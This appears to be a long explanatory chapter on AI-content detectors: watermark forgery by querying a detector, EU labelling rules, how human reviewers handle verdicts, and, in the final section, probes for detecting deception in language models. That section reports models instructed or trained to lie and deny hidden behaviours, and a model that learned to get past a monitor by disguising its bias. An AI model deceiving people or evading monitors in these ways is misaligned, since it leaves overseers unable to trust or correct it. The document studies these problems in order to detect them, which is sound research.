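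Someone can also forge the mark without knowing the key, by consulting the detector while writing. At each position the forger asks about the most likely next word and, if it is not green, tries the second most likely. If half of all words are green, the chance that at least one of the two is green is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. A 300-token text written this way has about 225 green tokens, and fewer than 190 are enough to pass. In the experiment, all 1,000 forged texts passed, and the forger asked the detector about 450 questions for each.

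This attack also worked on two older green list detectors. It threatens any detector whose answers let people work out the colour of individual words, for example by comparing precise scores before and after a small change. A company that can read the submitted texts might notice someone checking hundreds of slightly different versions, but VOW prevents this because it hides every user's text from the company, including a forger's.

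The person who presents a result can also influence it. An author who wants a negative result can submit a short excerpt, and an accuser can try several of the company's published records and report only the one that gives a positive. An institution can prevent this by deciding beforehand which text and record to use.

### Letting anyone run the test

*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a watermark that anyone could check without contacting the company. The company publishes a 32-bit identifier in a signed register. The identifier determines 96 yes-or-no values, each calculated from three of its bits. Every word the model might write counts as a vote on one of these values, and the model is more likely to choose words whose votes are correct. To check a text, people take the majority vote on each value and compare the results with the identifiers in the register.

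On texts of 2,000 tokens, the detector accepted all 30 unedited texts and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing, such as deleting a tenth of the tokens. On texts of 500 tokens, it accepted only 24 of 30 after the same deletion. It was most reliable on texts of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which is far longer than VOW needs. Fu and colleagues did not test paraphrasing.

The detector also rejected all 30 ordinary unmarked texts, although roughly 15 should have passed. An unmarked text should match about half of an identifier's values by chance, and the threshold for acceptance was half. The prototype must have used a stricter rule than the one Fu and colleagues describe, so we can learn little from its results about how often the published rule would produce false positives.

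The prototype by Fu and colleagues also has only a placeholder for an essential part of the design, the function that keeps each word's vote unpredictable but lets the public check it. If the public can read the votes, a forger can use them to choose words for a new text that fits an identifier already in the register. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The signatures do stop people from adding their own identifiers, as long as the company keeps its signing key safe.

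Hiding a complete digital signature in the text would prevent such forgery, because checking a signature does not help anyone produce one. But a signature takes a lot of text, about 1,000 tokens for one such scheme in *VOW*'s comparison. That scheme also failed when someone replaced words with synonyms, and it cut a small model's score on maths problems from 81% to 1%.

### Correct runs of a bad test

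None of these methods shows that the test itself is statistically sound. The detector for SelfHash, one of the older watermarks in the same comparison, wrongly flagged 136 of a million unmarked texts at a threshold that should have produced about ten false positives. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that the company had calculated all 136 results correctly. A company can also commit to a key that happens to flag too many human texts, like those Dao and colleagues found.

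However, a commitment makes the test easier to evaluate, because once the key and the test are fixed, outsiders can measure the false positive rate for that key. With VOW, the company also cannot see the texts, so it cannot recognize the known-answer cases and treat them differently. The work would still be considerable, because showing that the false positive rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 human texts with no false positives.

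Journalists who check pictures do not have these methods, but they can keep better records. The Intercept did not save its question, which made its first result harder to investigate. Lead Stories archived its chats and published its test files so that others could repeat the experiment. A detector could also display a fingerprint calculated from the contents of the file it tested. Gemini users would then have seen that the second result belonged to the first file.

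### What the EU requires

Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported that labelling of AI-generated content became mandatory in the EU on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that it can be detected. Systems launched before that date have a transition period.

Section 1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives rules for marking and detection. According to the Commission, independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the law, and signing it is voluntary.

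Companies that sign the code have to offer a detection tool for their own systems' output. According to the law firm Freshfields, they must either host the tool in the EU or let people run it locally, and it must comply with EU data protection law. The tool should normally be free, except for companies that have fewer than a million monthly users and face substantial costs in running it. Under the code, detection tools should also work together, so that people do not have to try each company's detector in turn.

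Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that companies must give access to relevant groups, such as researchers and users, and present results clearly. Companies do not have to offer tools that recognize AI content after someone has removed its marks, because the code treats that technology as too immature.

These duties cover access, cost and clarity, but a company could meet all of them with a website whose answers people have to take on trust, as they did with Gemini's. Running the detector locally would protect the user's text, but if the watermark uses a secret key, it could expose that key to forgers. Forgers can also use free access to a hosted detector to choose their words.

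### Who can use Claude's detector

Anthropic has signed the code, but its text watermark detector is still in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply for access. So can some companies that are legally required to check the marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic says it plans to expand access over time.

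A university can therefore apply to check a student's essay, but students are not on the list. If the detector gives a positive result, the student has to trust that the university and Anthropic tested the right text in full. At a minimum, the university could give the student the exact text it submitted, the date and the complete result, and repeat the check if the student disputes the result.

Anyone can check a second kind of mark, the Content Credential. When Claude generates a supported file, such as a PNG or JPEG image, it attaches this digitally signed label, which records where the file came from. Anthropic offers a free checker, and the signature lets everyone verify a label without giving them the means to forge one. But converting the file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove the label.

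## What the human reviewer should still do

Many organisations have a person approve each of a detector's verdicts before anyone acts on it. This makes someone responsible for the decision, but it improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce, which becomes harder as the detector improves.

### When a reviewer improves on the detector

Suppose a detector is right about 890 of 1,000 items and wrong about 110. A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong verdicts corrects 55 mistakes. If they also overturn a tenth of the right verdicts, they introduce 89 new ones, and the organisation would have done better without them. With two possible labels and a detector whose accuracy is a, the reviewer helps only if

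share of wrong verdicts overturned / share of right verdicts overturned > a / (1 − a)

If a detector is right 89% of the time, the reviewer has to be about eight times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a right one to correct as many errors as they introduce. If it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be 99 times as likely.

### People who see the verdict first

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious lie detector. Each person read ten short statements about events such as operations and car accidents, about half of them lies. The researchers, who knew which statements were lies, made the verdicts right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other, and told each group its figure. Each verdict was a point on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth",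 and participants answered on the same scale.

With the better detector, participants had an area under the curve of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. With the poor one, they scored 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Loconte and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which an algorithm was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

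On a 100-point scale, participants moved the detector's "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "truth", but its "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". The more confident a "lie" verdict was, the further they moved from it. Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who ignored the detector would also end up further from its extreme scores than from its moderate ones. But participants did not move further from more confident "truth" verdicts, so arithmetic cannot explain everything. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and dislike calling someone a liar. That dislike may be wise when an accusation has consequences, but accusations in this study had none.

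Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them synthetic. The researchers chose faces that most people can classify unaided. Each face came with advice, supposedly from AI or from other people, that was right only half the time. Participants classified 66% of the faces correctly, compared with a baseline of 67% for people without advice. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference.

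Participants agreed with right advice much more often than with wrong advice. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the advice strategically, but people who ignored it completely would show almost the same gap, because they would agree with right advice whenever they judged the face correctly.

| | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if people ignored the advice | 26.8 of 40 | 13.2 of 40 |
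| Actual | 30.3 of 40 | 17.3 of 40 |

The advice swayed participants on about four extra faces in 40, whether it was right or wrong. They had some ability to judge faces but showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad. The baseline may also be too low, because people in the earlier study that supplied the faces judged them correctly about 72% of the time. Compared with that figure, the advice did more harm than good.

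Participants rejected 57% of the wrong advice and 24% of the right advice, a ratio of about 2.3. By the formula above, reviewers who behaved like this would improve a detector only if it was right less than 70% of the time. They would do worse on faces that people cannot classify unaided.

Telling reviewers a detector's error rate may not help much either. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, analysed answers from 390 of the 400 people they recruited. Each person judged 32 faces with one fictitious detector and 32 with another. The researchers told them that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, although both were right half the time. That difference should have mattered a great deal, because if both detectors caught every fake, a flag from the 3% detector would be 33 times as likely for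 a fake as for a real image, and a flag from the 30% detector 3.3 times as likely.

Participants' average trust was 3.75 out of 7 for the better detector and 3.62 for the worse one. One group followed 59% of the better detector's flags and 53% of the worse one's. Another group, who had first read about harms such as fake kidnappings, followed the worse detector's flags more often (63%, against 57% for the better one). This reversal is hard to interpret because the reading had not made participants rate deepfakes as riskier.

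Both groups followed "real" labels more often (67% to 74% of the time) than "synthetic" ones. Zhou and colleagues think participants may have assumed that a detector that flags too many real images rarely misses a fake. That would be a reasonable guess if the two detectors differed only in their thresholds, but nobody had told participants the detection rates. Reviewers need to know both error rates or, better still, what share of the flags in their own work are correct.

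### Explanations that people can check

A detector can also show reasons for its verdict, for example by highlighting part of a face. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* (2026) tested visual explanations with 381 UK residents who judged possible deepfake images. The explanations raised accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance, which usually means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants often accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.

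People's accuracy can rise even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time and people follow 70% of its verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right. They will be right 62% of the time. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 74%, although they now accept more of the detector's mistakes. This may have happened in the UK experiment, but the participants' rejection of correct advice suggests that it does not fully explain the result.

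*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written explanations, which raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a program reports that there is a route through a maze. Without seeing the route, a person has to believe the program or solve the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can trace it and, if it crosses a wall, reject it and search for another.

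Help of this kind can make even a poor program useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images correctly 80% of the time and a program that does so only 10% of the time, but whose right answers the person can always recognise. The person accepts those and works out the rest alone, so together they are right

10% + 90% × 80% = 82%

of the time. Highlighted words in an essay give no such help. They show what influenced the detector, but a person might have written the same words. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which describes an experiment on fact-checking, cites earlier research in which highlights did little for people's ability to judge claims but could lead them to accept advice that was demonstrably wrong.

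Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in all five comparisons where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also outperformed both when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. This split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the studies' results were public.

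*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes their claim, arguing that an explanation that proves nothing can still correlate with whether the answer is right. For example, if an image detector highlights a television channel's logo, an editor has reason to doubt the flag without knowing whether the picture is real. This objection is correct in principle, but the editor would need cases with known answers to learn which highlights accompany mistakes, and developers could use the same cases to correct the detector's scores.

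The experiments on detector advice are consistent with Fok and Weld's argument. Loconte, Pearson and Zhou and their colleagues gave people nothing to check a verdict with, and the explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people reject wrong advice. But none of these experiments compared checkable and uncheckable explanations of the same verdicts, so they are only a weak test of the argument.

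Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because nobody can know at the time whether a given piece of advice is right. They would call reliance appropriate when people follow the machine if it is more likely to be right than they are, and their own judgment otherwise. A person who is right 60% of the time should then accept the verdict of a detector that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This is sensible for someone who cannot check the verdict, but if they always accept it, their approval adds nothing to accuracy.

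Few of the properties that detectors look for have a proof as simple as a route through a maze. One exception is an altered photograph whose original turns up, as it did for Full Fact's picture of Shabana Mahmood, because anyone can compare the two. But failing to find an original does not prove that a picture is authentic, just as a route that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about the justifications that language models give for their answers, which is that making them more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones requires outside information suited to the subject.

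### Judging before seeing the verdict

People who cannot check a detector's verdict may still add something if they judge the item independently and make different mistakes from the detector. In the study by Postiglione and colleagues, 200 people rated videos without seeing the scores of the 95 video detectors. Half of them rated videos from the standard benchmark and half rated the home videos, with about six people per video. The researchers then averaged the people's pooled ratings with the detectors' pooled scores.

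| Videos | People pooled | Detectors pooled | People and detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 89.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Home videos | 92.8% | 60.7% | 92.4% |

Of the 27 confident mistakes in the pooled human ratings, 22 were fakes rated as real, while all eight of the detectors' confident mistakes were real videos flagged as fake. On the benchmark, where both groups did well, averaging human and detector ratings corrected some of each group's mistakes. On the home videos, the detectors performed too poorly for averaging to raise accuracy, despite the claim in the paper's title that such combinations improve detection in "low-to-medium quality" videos.

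Averaging eliminated confident mistakes on both sets of videos. The researchers defined these as scores more than 0.7 from the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. But averaging makes such mistakes rare almost automatically, because the average can be that far off only if the people and the detectors are each wrong by more than 0.4.

A newsroom cannot expect the same benefit from one colleague, since the study used several people per video and gave more weight to those who had done well on other videos. But it can copy the procedure by having reviewers record their judgment before seeing the detector's score, then combining the two by a fixed rule it has tested on cases with known answers. This makes sense only where reviewers do better than chance. Most readers judging text do not, so their opinions would mainly add noise.

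### Keeping reviewers' skills

Reviewers who use a detector every day might also become worse at judging without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect at MIT in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. Over four weeks, 67 people took part in three sessions. In each, they judged four news items, each with a headline and a picture, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

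The discussions raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items, participants did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

This is not clear evidence that they had lost a skill. At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, they were only 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, with a 95% interval from 15.3 points worse to 1.7 points better. Tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot could explain the larger drop. Participants may also have lost interest, which the study can't rule out because no group did the same tasks without AI. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot got wrong, so nobody had to resist bad advice.

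The study gives reason to doubt that people learn to spot fakes just by working with a good adviser. Eighteen participants began as sceptics and came to trust the chatbot. Some of them said it had taught them to recognise false information, but the group as a whole did not improve.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting some cases where the detector appears to have given the wrong verdict and others where the verdict is right. The results measure the two shares in the formula for whether a reviewer helps.

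### Evidence the detector did not use

Reviewers can contribute more by finding evidence the detector never had than by rereading a flagged item. Other footage settled the question for the Netanyahu video, and a witness's account helped with the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

For a photograph, a reviewer can ask for the camera's original file and the frames taken just before and after, or look for other people's pictures of the same event. A musician may have the project file and separate recordings of each instrument. A writer may have notes and a document history showing the text growing over several days, and can answer questions about why they made a particular argument.

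A writer's denial that they used AI is weak evidence, because people who did use it also deny it. A finished first draft is weaker evidence than a document history, because a chatbot can write one in seconds.

Missing evidence is harder to interpret. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, a flagged essay has a 49% chance of being machine-written. Suppose 95% of students who used AI cannot produce convincing drafts, but neither can 30% of honest students, because nobody told them to keep any. The absence of drafts then raises the probability to 75%. If the university had told all students at the start of term to save their drafts, and only 5% of honest students had failed to do so, the same absence would raise it to 95%. These shares are invented, but they show why it helps to announce in advance what evidence a reviewer will ask for.

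Reviewers who know the detector's score may also let it influence how they interpret the evidence. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people anchored on an AI's explanation when they saw it before forming their own view. To avoid this, one person can assess the drafts without knowing the score, and a colleague can then combine that assessment with the score.

### Deciding on consequences

In October 2026, NPR reported on Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client paid her for the sample but hired someone else, and told NPR that she had chosen based on experience and fit, not the detectors. McGraw believes she lost the larger job because of the flags.

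The public account does not establish who wrote the sample or why the client chose another writer. Several detectors could make the same mistake, so their agreement is not conclusive. The client would have learned more by asking McGraw for her notes and drafts than by running another detector.

Neil Clarke edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he temporarily stopped accepting them. Clarke does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". A magazine can turn down a story without proving anything about its author, and a wrong rejection does much less damage than a public charge of cheating.

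A quiet rejection still harms writers, because they cannot answer a suspicion they never hear about. If many magazines use the same detector, a writer whose style it misclassifies as AI could lose work at all of them. McGraw fears another flag, so she now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of looking human.

Musicians face similar risks. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, relays reports that detectors have flagged human-made electronic music, including tracks from the 1980s. Those tracks are good test cases because they are older than today's music generators, so the correct answer is known. The article gives no error rates, so it does not show how common the mistake is. But some platforms, including Bandcamp, ban AI-generated music, and a musician falsely flagged there could lose income and reputation.

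The rule for setting a threshold by the harm of each kind of error can also help reviewers choose a response that fits the evidence. If asking a student for drafts does a twentieth as much harm as missing a violation, it is worth doing once the probability of a violation exceeds about 5%. Failing the student requires a much higher probability, and expelling them requires an even higher one. A flag alone can therefore be enough reason to question a student but not to penalize them. People have to make this decision because the detector's score doesn't account for what the accused person stands to lose.

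### Hearing appeals

In May 2026 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned that AI detectors were creating "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". According to NPR, it said writers worry about how to defend themselves against a false accusation. To do so, they need the exact text and result, as with a watermark check, along with the detector's version and how often its label is wrong on similar writing. Someone other than the original reviewer should hear the appeal, since people are often reluctant to reverse their own decisions.

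Rerunning the same version of the detector on the same text will usually reproduce the mistake. A rerun can reveal that someone uploaded the wrong file, but it adds no evidence about who wrote the text. The reviewer should decide the appeal on evidence from outside the detector. The writer should also be able to win without proving human authorship, because a person who typed an essay straight into a web form may have no proof.

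Appeals also help the organisation estimate the detector's false positive rate. When outside evidence clears someone, the organisation can be fairly certain that the flag was wrong. If 40 people win appeals over 10,000 human-written essays, the false positive rate is at least about 0.4%. The true rate can be well above that because many people do not contest a flag. McGraw, for example, let the matter drop because she considered the job minor. If only half of the people wrongly flagged appeal and win, the rate is about 0.8%.

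Nobody appeals when a detector misses a fake, so an organisation that adjusts its threshold only in response to complaints will tend to raise it without noticing how many more fakes the detector then misses. To find out, reviewers can pick some unflagged items at random and ask for the same drafts or original files they would request after a flag.

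## Detectors of deception in AI systems

When a detector wrongly flags a writer, the writer can show drafts and answer questions. An AI system's account of itself is weaker evidence, because a system that gave a deceptive answer could also give a deceptive explanation. Researchers therefore try to detect deception from the model's internal calculations. Their detectors separate honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly in some tests and hardly at all in others. It is often unclear whether the answers labelled deceptive were actually deceptive.

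### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

To find a detector's weights, researchers record a model's activations on examples labelled honest or deceptive. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made these examples with pairs of instructions. One asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asked it to pretend to be a dishonest one. After each instruction, the researchers inserted the same true statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and ignored its last few words. Because the statement was identical, only the instruction could make the activations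 differ. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also uses the honest instruction.

Suppose each token had just two activations, averaging 1 and 3 in honest examples and 3 and 2 in deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest averages from the deceptive ones gives weights of 2 and −1. The average honest example scores (2 × 1) − (1 × 3) = −1, and the average deceptive one scores (2 × 3) − (1 × 2) = 4. A new answer with activations of 2.5 and 2 scores 3, which is much closer to the deceptive average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead used logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples.

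The probe scores each token in an answer, and the answer's score is the average of those token scores. To set the threshold, researchers run the probe on the model's answers to ordinary requests and choose the score that only 1% of those answers exceed.

### From 96% to 73%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on richer scenarios than the statements it was trained on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one in which a model acts as a trading bot, might trade on an inside tip, and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information.

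The reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent error in the published code for setting the threshold. When they corrected the error, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

The correction raises the share of missed deception from at most 4% to about 27%, but only slightly lowers the chance that a flag is right. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, that chance falls from about 9% to 7%.

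The 1% false positive rate also applies only to everyday requests. It does not show how often the probe flags an honest answer from a model that has a reason to lie, which is what someone investigating a suspicious answer needs to know.

A detector can also have a high area under the curve but a poor detection rate at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The probe for false statements had an area under the curve of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the runs that contained such statements at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. The detection rate is per run while the false positive rate is per turn, so if errors were independent, an innocent run of 20 turns would have a 33% chance of at least one flag at the 2% threshold.

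The agents in that test were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts. The probe could therefore use only evidence already in the text, and its results provide little evidence about whether it could detect an intention that Gemini did not reveal.

### Other kinds of lies

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a wider collection of honest answers and lies. In one setting, a model is told to deceive and then judges whether a statement is true. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers correctly. Other settings use models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and a method based on follow-up questions both performed close to chance in many settings.

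In a later, larger comparison, Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open models to lie about trivia questions and found that detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and to deny it when asked.

The table gives median results for the trained models and, for comparison, for the models they were built from when those were instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers the detector does not flag, so guessing gives 50%.

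| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Area under the curve, instructed lies | Area under the curve, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Language model reading the written reasoning | – | 82% | – | – |

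When models had been trained to lie, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but at its preset threshold it did barely better than guessing. The threshold was therefore part of the problem, as it often is when image detectors are used on images from a new generator. The language model in the last row had an advantage because the researchers had kept only the lies in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

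Deception may be harder to detect when no instruction prompted it. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors had an area under the curve of 0.90 to 1.00 for prompted deception, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for unprompted deception.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

One explanation is that a probe trained on pairs of instructions learns to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how good such a probe would look. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, its verdicts match whether the model lied at a rate of

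½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

If a model lies 2% of the time when told to be honest and 96% of the time when told to deceive, and the two instructions are equally common, a probe that detects only which instruction the model received will be right about whether it is lying 97% of the time. The probe could still be useless on a model that lies without being told to.

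von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for this kind of mistake. They had three models answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the easier test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character. In the harder test, the true and false answers both followed the character's prompt.

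A separate test asked for a sum, such as 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", followed the formatting instruction, while the right one, "(13)", did not. The table shows the area under the curve on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
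| Trained on the DolusChat collection | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The bracket test is the clearest evidence against the older probes, because nobody disputes what 7 + 6 is. These probes mostly scored wrong answers as more honest than correct ones, so they seem to respond to whether the model follows instructions. The newest probe avoids this because its training examples include correct answers that disobey an instruction. Its perfect score is therefore unsurprising, and it may have other weaknesses. On another model, Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test but only 0.17 on the same-prompt test, so something else must have caused its errors there.

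The same-prompt results can be read differently. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, but someone who thinks the model is only playing a part might say it wasn't lying.

### The lack of reliable labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argue that disagreements like this are the main bottleneck. Testing a deception detector requires examples that people can confidently label honest or deceptive, and the researchers think too few exist. They most want to detect strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement alone does not qualify, since the system may be mistaken.

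A label therefore depends on what the system believes and wants. Smith and colleagues count a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict what it does. People can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they know roughly what it wants, such as food. They know much less about what a language model wants, if anything, and a chatbot's only actions may be further statements.

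A stick insect deceives birds without planning to. Smith and colleagues think the same may be true of a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Researchers could test this by changing what the prompt says about the monitor and checking whether the summaries change too.

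Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way. The model answered 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% of them after the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm. That score is close to guessing, whereas a model that lied to thwart the user by choosing the wrong answer every time would score near zero. The researchers traced the errors to a single internal feature associated with refusing requests, which kept the model from using the correct option. Suppressing that feature restored accuracy to 93%. This suggests that the errors came from a refusal reflex rather than an attempt to deceive, although Liars' Bench counts wrong answers in a similar setting as lies.

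**Role-play or intent.** In MASK, a set of honesty tests, one prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents after a possible breach. The president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, in a reply that began "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label the answer dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often said an AI safety researcher. This doesn't prove that Gemini had treated the scene as fiction when it answered the president, because the later question may itself have prompted that idea.

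**A lie or a changed belief.** Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A tester might label Gemini's claim to be Qwen a lie, because it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. But the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to give up the claim, whereas with the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its answer honest.

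### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues examine five workarounds and conclude that each helps but none is sufficient.

Researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false, without asking why the model made them. These known falsehoods are much easier to collect than examples of strategic deception. However, this approach misses deception that uses true but misleading statements, and researchers still need to know what the model believes, including during role-play.

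*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) relies mostly on the conversation itself for evidence of what a model believes. If a software tool reports that a test failed and the model then tells the user it passed, people can label the statement false without a theory of the model's intentions. The researchers collected 163,016 such conversations, about half of which contained falsehoods, and trained larger probes that combine several layers. The probes had an area under the curve of at least 0.98 on Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, for all but the smallest model. This test left out answers that a language model judge found only partly false, which probably made it easier.

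Another source of labels is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. When a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, that is unusually clear evidence of deception. But testers who rely on this alone will label deceptive answers as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intent, so they cannot tell whether their detector would catch those cases. This weakness is becoming more serious. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

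Developers can also train a belief into a model, for example by giving it many invented documents that treat a claim as true. They then have to check whether the model believes the claim or only repeats it. Smith and colleagues cite work in which the method succeeded with some beliefs and failed with others, especially implausible ones. If the training also teaches the model to hide the belief, asking the model about it no longer works as a check.

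Real incidents are less artificial than staged tests. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that it did not, the conflict between its action and its report is better evidence of deception than a conflict between two statements. But real tasks allow more innocent explanations, such as ambiguous instructions, and today's models may seldom deceive strategically in natural settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes could outperform language models at spotting harmful steps by agents, but the researchers had instructed those agents to carry out a hidden task.

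A detector trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception. A company would need that confirmation before taking a costly step like withdrawing a model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports near-chance results on spontaneous deception, which is a reason not to assume that such a detector would work.

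### Models with planted behaviours

The best reply to Smith and colleagues is that developers can create test cases with known answers by training a model to do something specific and deny it. Researchers call such a model a "model organism". The developers know what training it received, and for comparison they can use a model with a different hidden behaviour, which can honestly deny the first model's behaviour.

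Cooney and colleagues checked whether their models held the planted beliefs. They had trained one model to treat every user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form, "je suis allée". Across unfamiliar tasks like this, the versions built on Qwen 3.6 showed the planted belief 78% of the time. This is better evidence than a denial because the belief affected tasks where the model had no reason to mention it.

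To show that a model is lying, researchers must first find some other way to reveal its belief, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can already detect. The tests would exclude lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning or behaviour, and those may matter most.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own. In the best case, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but one of them did have it. The conversations had the same structure, so a person reading them could not have told which model was lying. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

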